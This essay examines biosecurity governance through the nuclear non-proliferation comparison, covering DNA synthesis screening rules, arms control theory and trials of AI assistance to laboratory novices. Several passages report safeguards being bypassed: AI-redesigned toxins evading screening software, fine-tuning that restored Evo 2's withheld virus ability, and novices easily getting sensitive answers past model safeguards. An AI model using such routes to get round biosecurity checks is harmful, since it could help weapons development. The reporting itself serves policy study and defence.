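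In June 2006 a reporter for the British newspaper *The Guardian* ordered 78 letters of smallpox virus DNA, out of a genome of about 185,000, under an invented company name and had them delivered to a house in London. The fragment was harmless, but many companies were not screening their orders at all. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended common screening standards and a rule that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that followed them.

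The companies had already begun to organise, partly to head off badly written laws. In 2009 two large suppliers proposed a fully automatic check against a continually updated list of dangerous sequences, which would be faster and cheaper than using human experts. Critics thought it weaker than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. In November those two companies and three others founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to compare every order with databases of dangerous organisms, have an expert review any match, check customers, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders. Like the nuclear suppliers before them, they could be undercut by companies that skipped these checks.

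The US government followed in 2010 with voluntary guidance for companies that sold double-stranded DNA, the form most useful for building genes. Companies were to check for dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more, including any hidden in longer orders. Compliance was widespread by 2015, according to a review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre. The institute also argued that requiring federally funded scientists to buy from compliant companies would give companies a strong incentive to comply, since those scientists bought so much of the DNA.

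In 2023 the US health department cut the recommended screening length to 50 letters and extended its advice to RNA, benchtop synthesis machines, resellers and buyers (HHS 2023). It also recommended screening for dangerous genes from organisms that are not on any official list.

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October, made screening a condition of federal funding. The White House presented the resulting rules, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), as a way to manage the risks of AI. From 26 April 2025, federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that declared they followed the framework. A second stage in October 2026 would have lowered the screening length from 200 letters to 50, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. But President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025,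 before the agencies had produced the technical standards and tests it called for. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's starting date, he ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

| Rule | Who it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | Member companies | Voluntary |
| US guidance, 2010 | Companies selling double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
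| US guidance, 2023 | Companies, resellers, machine makers and buyers | Voluntary |
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers | Condition of funding, under revision from May 2025 |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Companies and buyers in the UK | Voluntary |
| EU Biotech Act, proposed December 2025 | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of yearly worldwide revenue, if adopted |
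| US policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Condition of funding, fully in force from October 2027 |

### The American policy of November 2026

The replacement, issued on 5 November 2026, is the strictest American rule so far. Anyone with federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from suppliers on a public government list. To be listed, a supplier must submit every order of 50 letters or more to a verified screening service, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for universities.

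The biggest change is that companies can no longer simply declare that they comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the screening standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and have its staff test the checks by trying to get past them. Its job will be a little like the IAEA's, but it will examine suppliers and their software, not what customers do with the DNA.

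The policy also puts part of Church's proposal into practice. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

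*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says the American bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall, who had welcomed the voluntary guidance of 2010, noted that the rule covers only new benchtop machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. She added that scientists can alter an organism's DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic gene.

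The rule also leaves out privately funded buyers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. A supplier that wants their business may therefore find it simplest to screen everybody. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker would look for such a supplier.

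Only Congress can close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the first bipartisan bill to require private companies to screen DNA orders, and House members have their own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and leaders of DNA companies in an open letter asking for such a law, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, which helped organise the letter. Unusually, much of the industry wants the regulation, because it would bind competitors that skip the checks. Congress had passed neither bill by mid-November, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless they pass first. NTI therefore wants lawmakers to merge them and pass the result early in 2027.

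### Rules in other countries

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would go further than the American policy, because it would apply to every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever paid for the order. It would also cover benchtop machines and have member states audit the companies. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. Britain's guidance of October 2024 asks for much the same checks as the American guidance, but the government cannot enforce it. New Zealand included mandatory screening in a bill on genetic technology, but the bill stalled over its separate provisions on genetically modified organisms.

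China and India have no national screening rules, although the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to the IGSC and say they follow its protocol. Mehta and Hopkins think trade could achieve much of what a treaty would. American buyers account for about 30 to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to meet American standards to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

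This approach uses access to a large market as leverage, much as nuclear suppliers use access to their technology, except that the buyer sets the conditions. But a Chinese supplier could screen its exports to America and still sell to others without screening, and an attacker needs only one such supplier.

### What tests of screening have found

Epstein and colleagues describe a test in which MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 DNA companies, and 36 shipped them. The industry replied that the buyer was a real biosecurity organisation, so the test did not show that a stranger would have succeeded. That is a fair point, because checking the customer is half of the system, but a company that recognised the virus should still have asked why the buyer wanted it.

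Other tests examine the software alone. NIST sent the same set of sequences to several developers of screening tools without telling them which sequences were dangerous, and Mehta and Hopkins describe the results as encouraging. The set tested only the minimum every tool should catch, so a good score shows that a tool recognises known hazards.

AI may produce hazards that do not closely resemble known ones. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that some screening software missed them. Before publishing, the team warned the software's developers, most of whom improved their tools. The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs that the team judged most likely to work. The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the designs would have been poisonous. The study suggests that developers can fix screening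 software quickly once they learn of a weakness, but they will have to keep fixing it.

Sentinel Bio, an American charity that funds this work, has set goals for 2030 that suggest how far screening still has to go. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants attackers to remain unsure which companies are weakest, which is a reason not to publish each company's test results. The IAEA can name a country that breaks its agreement, but a public list of careless DNA companies would show attackers where to order.

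In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Monrad, Janika and Tessa of Sentinel Bio acknowledge that new laboratory techniques and more capable AI agents have weakened current methods, and that gene-length screening is no longer enough on its own. They say they will change priorities if screening becomes less reliable than they had hoped. They know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

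Each company can see only its own orders, a remaining weakness that Church's clearinghouse would help address. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes legal protection for companies that share information about suspicious customers, which would serve a similar purpose to the denial notices that nuclear suppliers send each other.

### Withholding viral data and vetting the users of AI

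Similar controls now apply to some AI systems, which developers and governments could regulate at several points. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) separately discusses general-purpose AI models, specialised biological tools, and the data used to train those tools.

A biological AI model learns patterns from DNA or protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can then predict the effects of changing a sequence or propose new ones. A developer can make such a model less useful for designing pathogens by leaving out some of the training data. In 2024 the American company EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and certain toxins from the training data for the public version of its protein model ESM3. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, released Evo 2, a model trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA.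 Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on them as a result.

Withholding data has little effect on most users, but it offers limited protection when anyone can download the model. In a later study, researchers restored some of Evo 2's missing ability by training it further on viruses. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological AI models in early 2025 and found that only about 3% had any safeguards.

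Researchers from Johns Hopkins University and elsewhere proposed a more systematic approach in *Science* in February 2026. They would sort biological data into five levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Nearly all data would stay open. The strictest controls would cover a small amount of new data that links changes in a virus to dangerous properties, such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers would work with this data in secure computing systems. The plan concentrates on unpublished data because nobody can recall genome sequences that are already public.

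Companies that run general-purpose chatbots can also block certain answers for the public and unblock them for people they have checked, because users reach the models through the companies' own computers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, and its safety policy allows looser settings for trusted users. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it announced a special access programme for vetted life science researchers, including those working on biological defence. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, only to organisations it had approved.

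Vetted access also applies to research results. Microsoft's team did not publish all the data from its toxin study. IBBIS holds the sensitive parts and decides which applicants may see them.

The US government has so far left most of these decisions to developers. Its July 2026 policy on high-risk research calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), but mostly exempts work that stays on a computer. An American laboratory could therefore face stricter checks when ordering a gene than when using AI to design one.

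### Access on conditions, without a treaty

Under both DNA screening and vetted AI access, people get something useful if they accept conditions, as countries do under the NPT. Most researchers only have to identify themselves, explain unusual requests and let a company keep records, which is far less than the NPT requires of a country. Nobody has to persuade biologists to accept these conditions, because honest users give up mainly time and some privacy.

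But customers have had no part in setting the terms for DNA and AI, which were written by suppliers, AI developers and a few governments. Non-nuclear countries, by contrast, helped negotiate the NPT. During the drafting of the 2010 guidance, the US government rejected a request to let customers appeal refused orders, saying that companies were already free to refuse business. A researcher in a poorer country may therefore lose access because the supplier has never heard of their university. If this happens to many researchers, the schemes will face the same complaint under Article X of the BWC as the Australia Group's export controls.

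A DNA company, like a supplier of live cultures, loses its influence over a customer once it delivers an order. An AI developer that keeps the model on its own computers can watch how an approved laboratory uses it and withdraw access the same day, which gives it more control over its customers than even a nuclear supplier has. The developer loses that control if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

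These schemes do not cover privately funded American buyers, owners of older benchtop machines, suppliers in countries without rules, or developers who release biological models without safeguards. They also do not cover governments that want biological weapons, because a state programme can own synthesizers, train its own models and employ its own biologists, and so never has to apply to a supplier. The NPT was written mainly for governments, while DNA screening and vetted AI access are aimed at individuals and small groups who depend on commercial suppliers.

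## Where the nuclear model fits biology and where it fails

The nuclear model fits some parts of biology better than others. Governments can guard the last stocks of smallpox virus much as they guard bomb-grade uranium, but they cannot guard a published gene sequence. Five tests help show where the model fits: whether the dangerous item is scarce, whether outsiders can detect work on it, how many suppliers it has, how widely civilians use it, and whether the main threat comes from states or individuals.

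| Test | Enriched uranium | Smallpox virus | Synthetic DNA | Published knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Somebody has to enrich every gram | Very rare, but one vial is enough to grow more | Companies make it cheaply to order | Copies are free |
| Detection | Large plants and stray particles often give the work away | A vial in a freezer gives no sign | A company can notice a suspicious order | Nobody can see what a reader intends |
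| Suppliers | Four companies hold nearly all commercial enrichment capacity | Two declared custodians | Many companies, plus machines in buyers' own laboratories | Anyone with a copy |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity and research | Almost none, apart from research on vaccines and drugs | Medicine, farming and most biological research | All of these and teaching |
| Main threat | States | States, and insiders at the two sites | Individuals and small groups | Both |

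Enriched uranium does well on all five tests, though there is some doubt about detection. Iraq hid its enrichment work for years, and the IAEA still does not know where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is.

Smallpox virus is the pathogen most like uranium, because two institutes hold all the declared stocks and almost nobody else needs it. The comparison holds only while nobody else can make the virus. Chyba and Greninger (2004), in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, thought it would be far harder to build than polio virus, because its genome is 25 times as long and the virus cannot form from its DNA alone. By 2017 Evans's team had overcome both difficulties for horsepox, a related virus.

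The only useful similarity between synthetic DNA and uranium is that most buyers still order it from a company that can refuse them. Benchtop DNA synthesizers remove that advantage unless the manufacturer makes them check each job. The nuclear model does not fit published knowledge at all. Governments can review an experiment before anyone publishes it, or control the materials a reader would need, but they cannot take the knowledge back once it is published.

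Enforcement may also be less effective against individuals than against states. A government that breaks the NPT can lose trade, fuel and reactor parts, and other countries can bomb its territory. A terrorist may have nothing comparable to lose. Chyba and Greninger doubted that the threat of punishment would deter some groups, so controls on individuals have to work before an attack.

### Chyba's case: few bottlenecks and no bargain

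Chyba and Greninger argued that nuclear lessons transfer poorly to biology, although they thought the nuclear system had worked. In 1975, when only six countries had nuclear weapons, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned of life in a "nuclear armed crowd". Almost thirty years later, only eight or nine countries had them. Making the bomb material was still difficult, and even centrifuges were beyond the reach of groups without state support. In his 2006 article, Chyba described the steps that produce this material as industrial bottlenecks that every weapons programme must pass through unless it steals the material.

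Biology has far less severe bottlenecks, and Chyba expected progress to widen the difference. He estimated that DNA synthesis was improving at least as fast as computer chips. Universities and companies were driving this progress, mostly for medicine and farming, and no government wanted to stop them. Attackers would not need a research programme, because legitimate scientists had already published the results. Chyba compared such attackers to "script kiddies", who release computer viruses that somebody else wrote.

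One objection to pessimism about biotechnology is that the crowded nuclear world Wohlstetter and Kennedy feared never arrived. Chyba and Greninger replied that biotechnology was already much more widely available than the means of making a bomb. That is true, but availability does not by itself produce attacks. Very few groups had ever tried to use biological weapons, and both articles urged analysts to find out how much of this was due to lack of ability and how much to lack of interest. Chyba pointed to the American diplomat George Kennan's 1947 article on the Soviet Union, which shaped American policy for decades and dealt almost entirely with Soviet motives. Counting laboratories, as nuclear analysts count centrifuges, reveals little about who wants to misuse them.

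Chyba and Greninger supported export controls and better security for pathogen stocks, and they warned against the "silver bullet fallacy" of rejecting a measure because it fails to solve the whole problem. They expected more from detecting and containing outbreaks, which also helps against natural disease. In 2003, doctors contained the new disease SARS by tracing and isolating patients, without a vaccine or a cure.

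Chyba and Greninger also borrowed the term "trigger list" from the nuclear suppliers. They proposed a list of defensive experiments that American agencies could carry out only with White House approval and under congressional oversight. Unlike the nuclear list, which restricts what a country sells to others, theirs would have restricted the government's own research. They worried that secret work on new pathogens would convince other countries that the United States was making weapons.

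Chyba's other main argument was that biology needs no bargain like the NPT's, because the BWC bans biological weapons for every member. He therefore called the BWC an arms control treaty rather than a non-proliferation treaty. When he wrote, infectious diseases were killing about 14 million people a year, mostly in developing countries. Those countries therefore had the most to gain from biotechnology and the most to lose if an accident led governments to restrict it.

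Those deaths also give poorer countries a reason to bargain. The anthrax letters killed five people, and Chyba admitted that slowing medical research to prevent another attack could look like sacrificing real lives in poor countries to avoid hypothetical risks. An African meeting in October 2005 called it "illegitimate" to address biological weapons without also addressing infectious disease. Although Chyba is right that countries need no reward for giving up biological weapons, many governments have wanted something in return for accepting the inspections and export controls that would enforce the ban.

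Chyba did not expect a new treaty soon, so he suggested working through companies. More than 2,300 companies had joined the UN Global Compact, a voluntary scheme covering human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. He thought governments and campaigners could press the few makers of DNA synthesizers into a similar scheme based on Church's proposals. The first American rule for synthesizers came in 2026.

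### The "dead zone" for arms control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offered a more general explanation in 2023, and Volpe applied it to biology in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). An arms control agreement has to give its members enough information to catch cheating without exposing unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard this is.

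The first feature is how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether weapons makers and civilian firms follow the same steps, how each side deploys the finished product, and how quickly a civilian plant could switch to military use. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need to look more closely. The second feature is how widely armies and the economy use the technology. If it is widespread, inspectors checking for one weapon will also see much that a country wants to keep secret.

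Vaynman and Volpe used case histories to rate 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, as high or low on each feature. They counted 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

| | Military and civilian uses look different | Military and civilian uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. The technology itself puts few obstacles in the way of an agreement | 6 cases, including nuclear technology since 1945 and biotechnology before 1953. Agreements may need intrusive inspections, but countries can tolerate them |
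| Many uses | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles. Agreements rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | 5 cases, including biotechnology since 1953, drones and cyber weapons. This is the "dead zone", where both problems meet |

Peaceful and military nuclear work are hard to tell apart by sight, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were hardly distinguishable from peaceful work. But nuclear technology has few uses and usually sits on isolated sites, so someone who inspects an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no wider security worry. They also thought inspections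 would help by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Biotechnology is at least as hard to classify as nuclear technology, and it has far more uses. American regulators approved the first genetically engineered drug in 1982 and had approved more than 125 by 2000. Inspectors could therefore see valuable trade secrets, and companies objected to this during the protocol talks.

The best support for the theory comes from technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. Space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States dropped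 its demand, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons as civilian spacecraft gained the ability to approach and dock with other objects. Each side could suspect the other's spacecraft, and three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also changed over these years, but the two technologies had different outcomes under the same governments.

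The theory fits biology less neatly than it appears to in its table. The BWC is an agreement in the dead zone, where the theory predicts that agreements fail. Vaynman and Volpe reasonably count it as support because it has no inspections, but the absence of a treaty would also have supported the theory.

Chemical weapons are a bigger difficulty. The chemical industry is at least as widespread as biotechnology, and many of its products are dual-use, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors who can visit at short notice. Vaynman and Volpe class chemistry as a technology with few uses because chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, but they describe the military role of biological weapons in the same way. If they had applied the same standard to both, biology would be in the same category as nuclear technology, and the lack of inspectors for biology would need another explanation.

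Politics may also explain why the BWC has no inspections. Volpe acknowledges that Soviet resistance helped keep them out of the treaty, and he dates the rapid growth in civilian uses of biotechnology to 1973, the year after the treaty opened for signature. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft verification protocol that many other members were ready to accept. Biology's many civilian uses made inspections more expensive and more intrusive, but governments could still have agreed to them.

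In the same collection, Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests that early weapons research can look exactly like medicine, but that its purpose becomes more obvious as a government moves towards a finished weapon. This supports Chyba's view that inspecting the largest production sites could still be worthwhile, even if inspections would miss a small laboratory.

Volpe recommends two ways around the dead zone. One is for governments to control a narrow part of the technology that outsiders can recognise, as they did in 1987 when they restricted exports of drones above a certain range and payload. Such rules can lose their relevance. By 2012 the 1987 restrictions covered only 7% of drone systems, and armies in Ukraine have since turned cheap commercial drones into weapons. In biology, the custody of smallpox virus is a similarly narrow control, and rebuilt viruses could make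 it less relevant.

Alternatively, governments can agree on behaviour that everyone can observe. The United States has promoted a norm against destroying satellites in tests, because any country with the right sensors can see the debris. The equivalent in biology would be a norm against using disease as a weapon, but other countries could respond only after the harm was done, and only if they knew that the outbreak was an attack. It took 13 years for Meselson's team to reach Sverdlovsk and trace the anthrax deaths to the army laboratory, so Volpe wants more support for the World Health Organization and the UN investigators who would do this work.

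### Between nuclear technology and computing

Elisa Harris is more hopeful about biology because she also compares it with computing. She considers nuclear technology the easiest for governments to control, information technology the hardest, and biology in between. A cyber weapon needs no special material, and about fifteen billion devices were connected to the internet when she wrote. Dangerous biology still requires organisms, equipment and some training.

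Harris also writes that governments created nuclear technology for weapons and later allowed civilian uses, so they controlled it from the start. Biology developed in universities, hospitals and companies, which already had their own interests when governments began to worry about weapons. By her count, fifteen countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants, while laboratories in many countries could work with dangerous pathogens.

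Harris surveys existing controls and finds that nuclear technology and biology have much more in common with each other than either has with computing. Both have a treaty, export control groups, and national rules on who may hold dangerous materials. The main thing biology lacks is international inspection of national activities. Biology also has some national controls for which she finds no nuclear equivalent, such as security reviews of experiments and of scientific papers before publication. But Harris counts a measure even if only one country has adopted it. Denmark's law on reviewing sensitive research appears in the same table as the IAEA's inspections, so the table shows which kinds of control are possible but not how well they work.

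Harris draws three lessons that apply to all three technologies. Governments accept limits when many lives are at stake, which helps explain why they have banned biological weapons but still use cyber weapons. Where they disagree about the danger, they want a reward for accepting limits. Controls stay weak unless governments, companies and scientists all accept some responsibility for them.

Harris's lesson about rewards contradicts Chyba. She observes that countries without advanced technology insisted on access to it in both the nuclear and the biological case, and the history of Article X of the BWC supports her. Chyba explains why biology should not need a bargain, but Harris describes more accurately how governments have behaved. She still concludes that the two fields cannot share one system, and expects progress to come from many partial measures.

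### Hands-on skill as a hidden bottleneck

Chyba assumes that someone with the right equipment and published instructions can get the right result. Some specialists doubt this because much laboratory work depends on "tacit knowledge", practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Some nuclear experts had already argued that blueprints cannot replace experience in bomb design.

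Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that expertise and good management matter more to a biological weapons programme than access to materials. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, interviewed the scientists who built the polio virus in 2002 and found that they relied on craft skills that their published paper did not fully convey. Aum Shinrikyo's failure also supports this argument, because the cult obtained a vaccine strain of anthrax bacteria and never learned to spray it properly.

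If skill is the bottleneck, governments should focus more on the people who have it. After the Cold War the United States paid to move former Soviet weapons scientists, both nuclear and biological, into peaceful work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also warns governments against relying on the claim that their defences would defeat any biological attack. Defences are generally weak, so the claim may encourage an attacker. She would rather stress how much biological weapons cost and how little they achieve.

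The need for skill is a less dependable barrier than the need for enriched uranium. Inspectors cannot measure skill, suppliers cannot withhold it, and a government can usually hire or train skilled people, as the Soviet Union did. The barrier therefore matters most for individuals and small groups, and for them it may be falling. Chyba argued that manufacturers were building more skill into kits and machines, and cited undergraduates who had produced impressive work during a ten-week event in 2004. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. They think biosecurity specialists risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

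### Can AI replace the missing skill?

AI chatbots offer a way to test this, since they can answer a beginner's questions at every step. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teaching. Their tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

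| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Success at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

AI made no measurable difference to whether people completed the core tasks. It probably helped with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have had no effect or even made success less likely.

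The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that about 21 people in the AI group (27%) would finish the core tasks, but only four did. With so few successes, the researchers had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn laboratory technique partly by watching.

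The results for people without AI are less reassuring than the comparison between the groups. Five beginners completed the core tasks in at most 156 hours, using only the internet for instruction. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it seemed to depend on skills normally taught by a mentor. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and did not ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. An attacker would have to do all of that, then produce and spread a weapon.

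Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect when the work stayed on a computer. They gave 57 beginners difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that a beginner with AI knows more than a virologist. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help, which suggests that the beginners were not making full use of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

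Together, the two studies suggest that the AI of 2025 was much better at supplying knowledge than skill. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the volunteers' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Some people who seemed to lack skill had been following bad instructions. Advice is easier to improve than a beginner's manual skill, and they report that models from 2026 gave more accurate answers.

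The laboratory trial is therefore weak evidence that skill will remain a barrier. The AI models it tested are more than a year old, and companies have replaced them several times. Even with perfect AI advice, a beginner would still have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory and practise, so some of the barrier would remain. The main obstacle to building nuclear weapons is physical. Someone with a perfect AI explanation of enrichment would still need thousands of centrifuges and tonnes of uranium.

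### The same comparison in AI governance

Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn on both the nuclear and the biological systems. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied the IAEA and the BWC alongside agreements on chemical weapons, American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and arms exports. They concluded that an international AI agreement would need strong verification, which the BWC lacks, and could attract members by sharing the technology's benefits, as the IAEA does. Vaynman and Volpe are less optimistic. They expect military and civilian AI to look alike and to spread throughout armies and economies, which would put AI in the dead zone with biotechnology. They suggest that countries agree on how they may use AI, since outsiders can observe the effects of its use without inspecting the systems.
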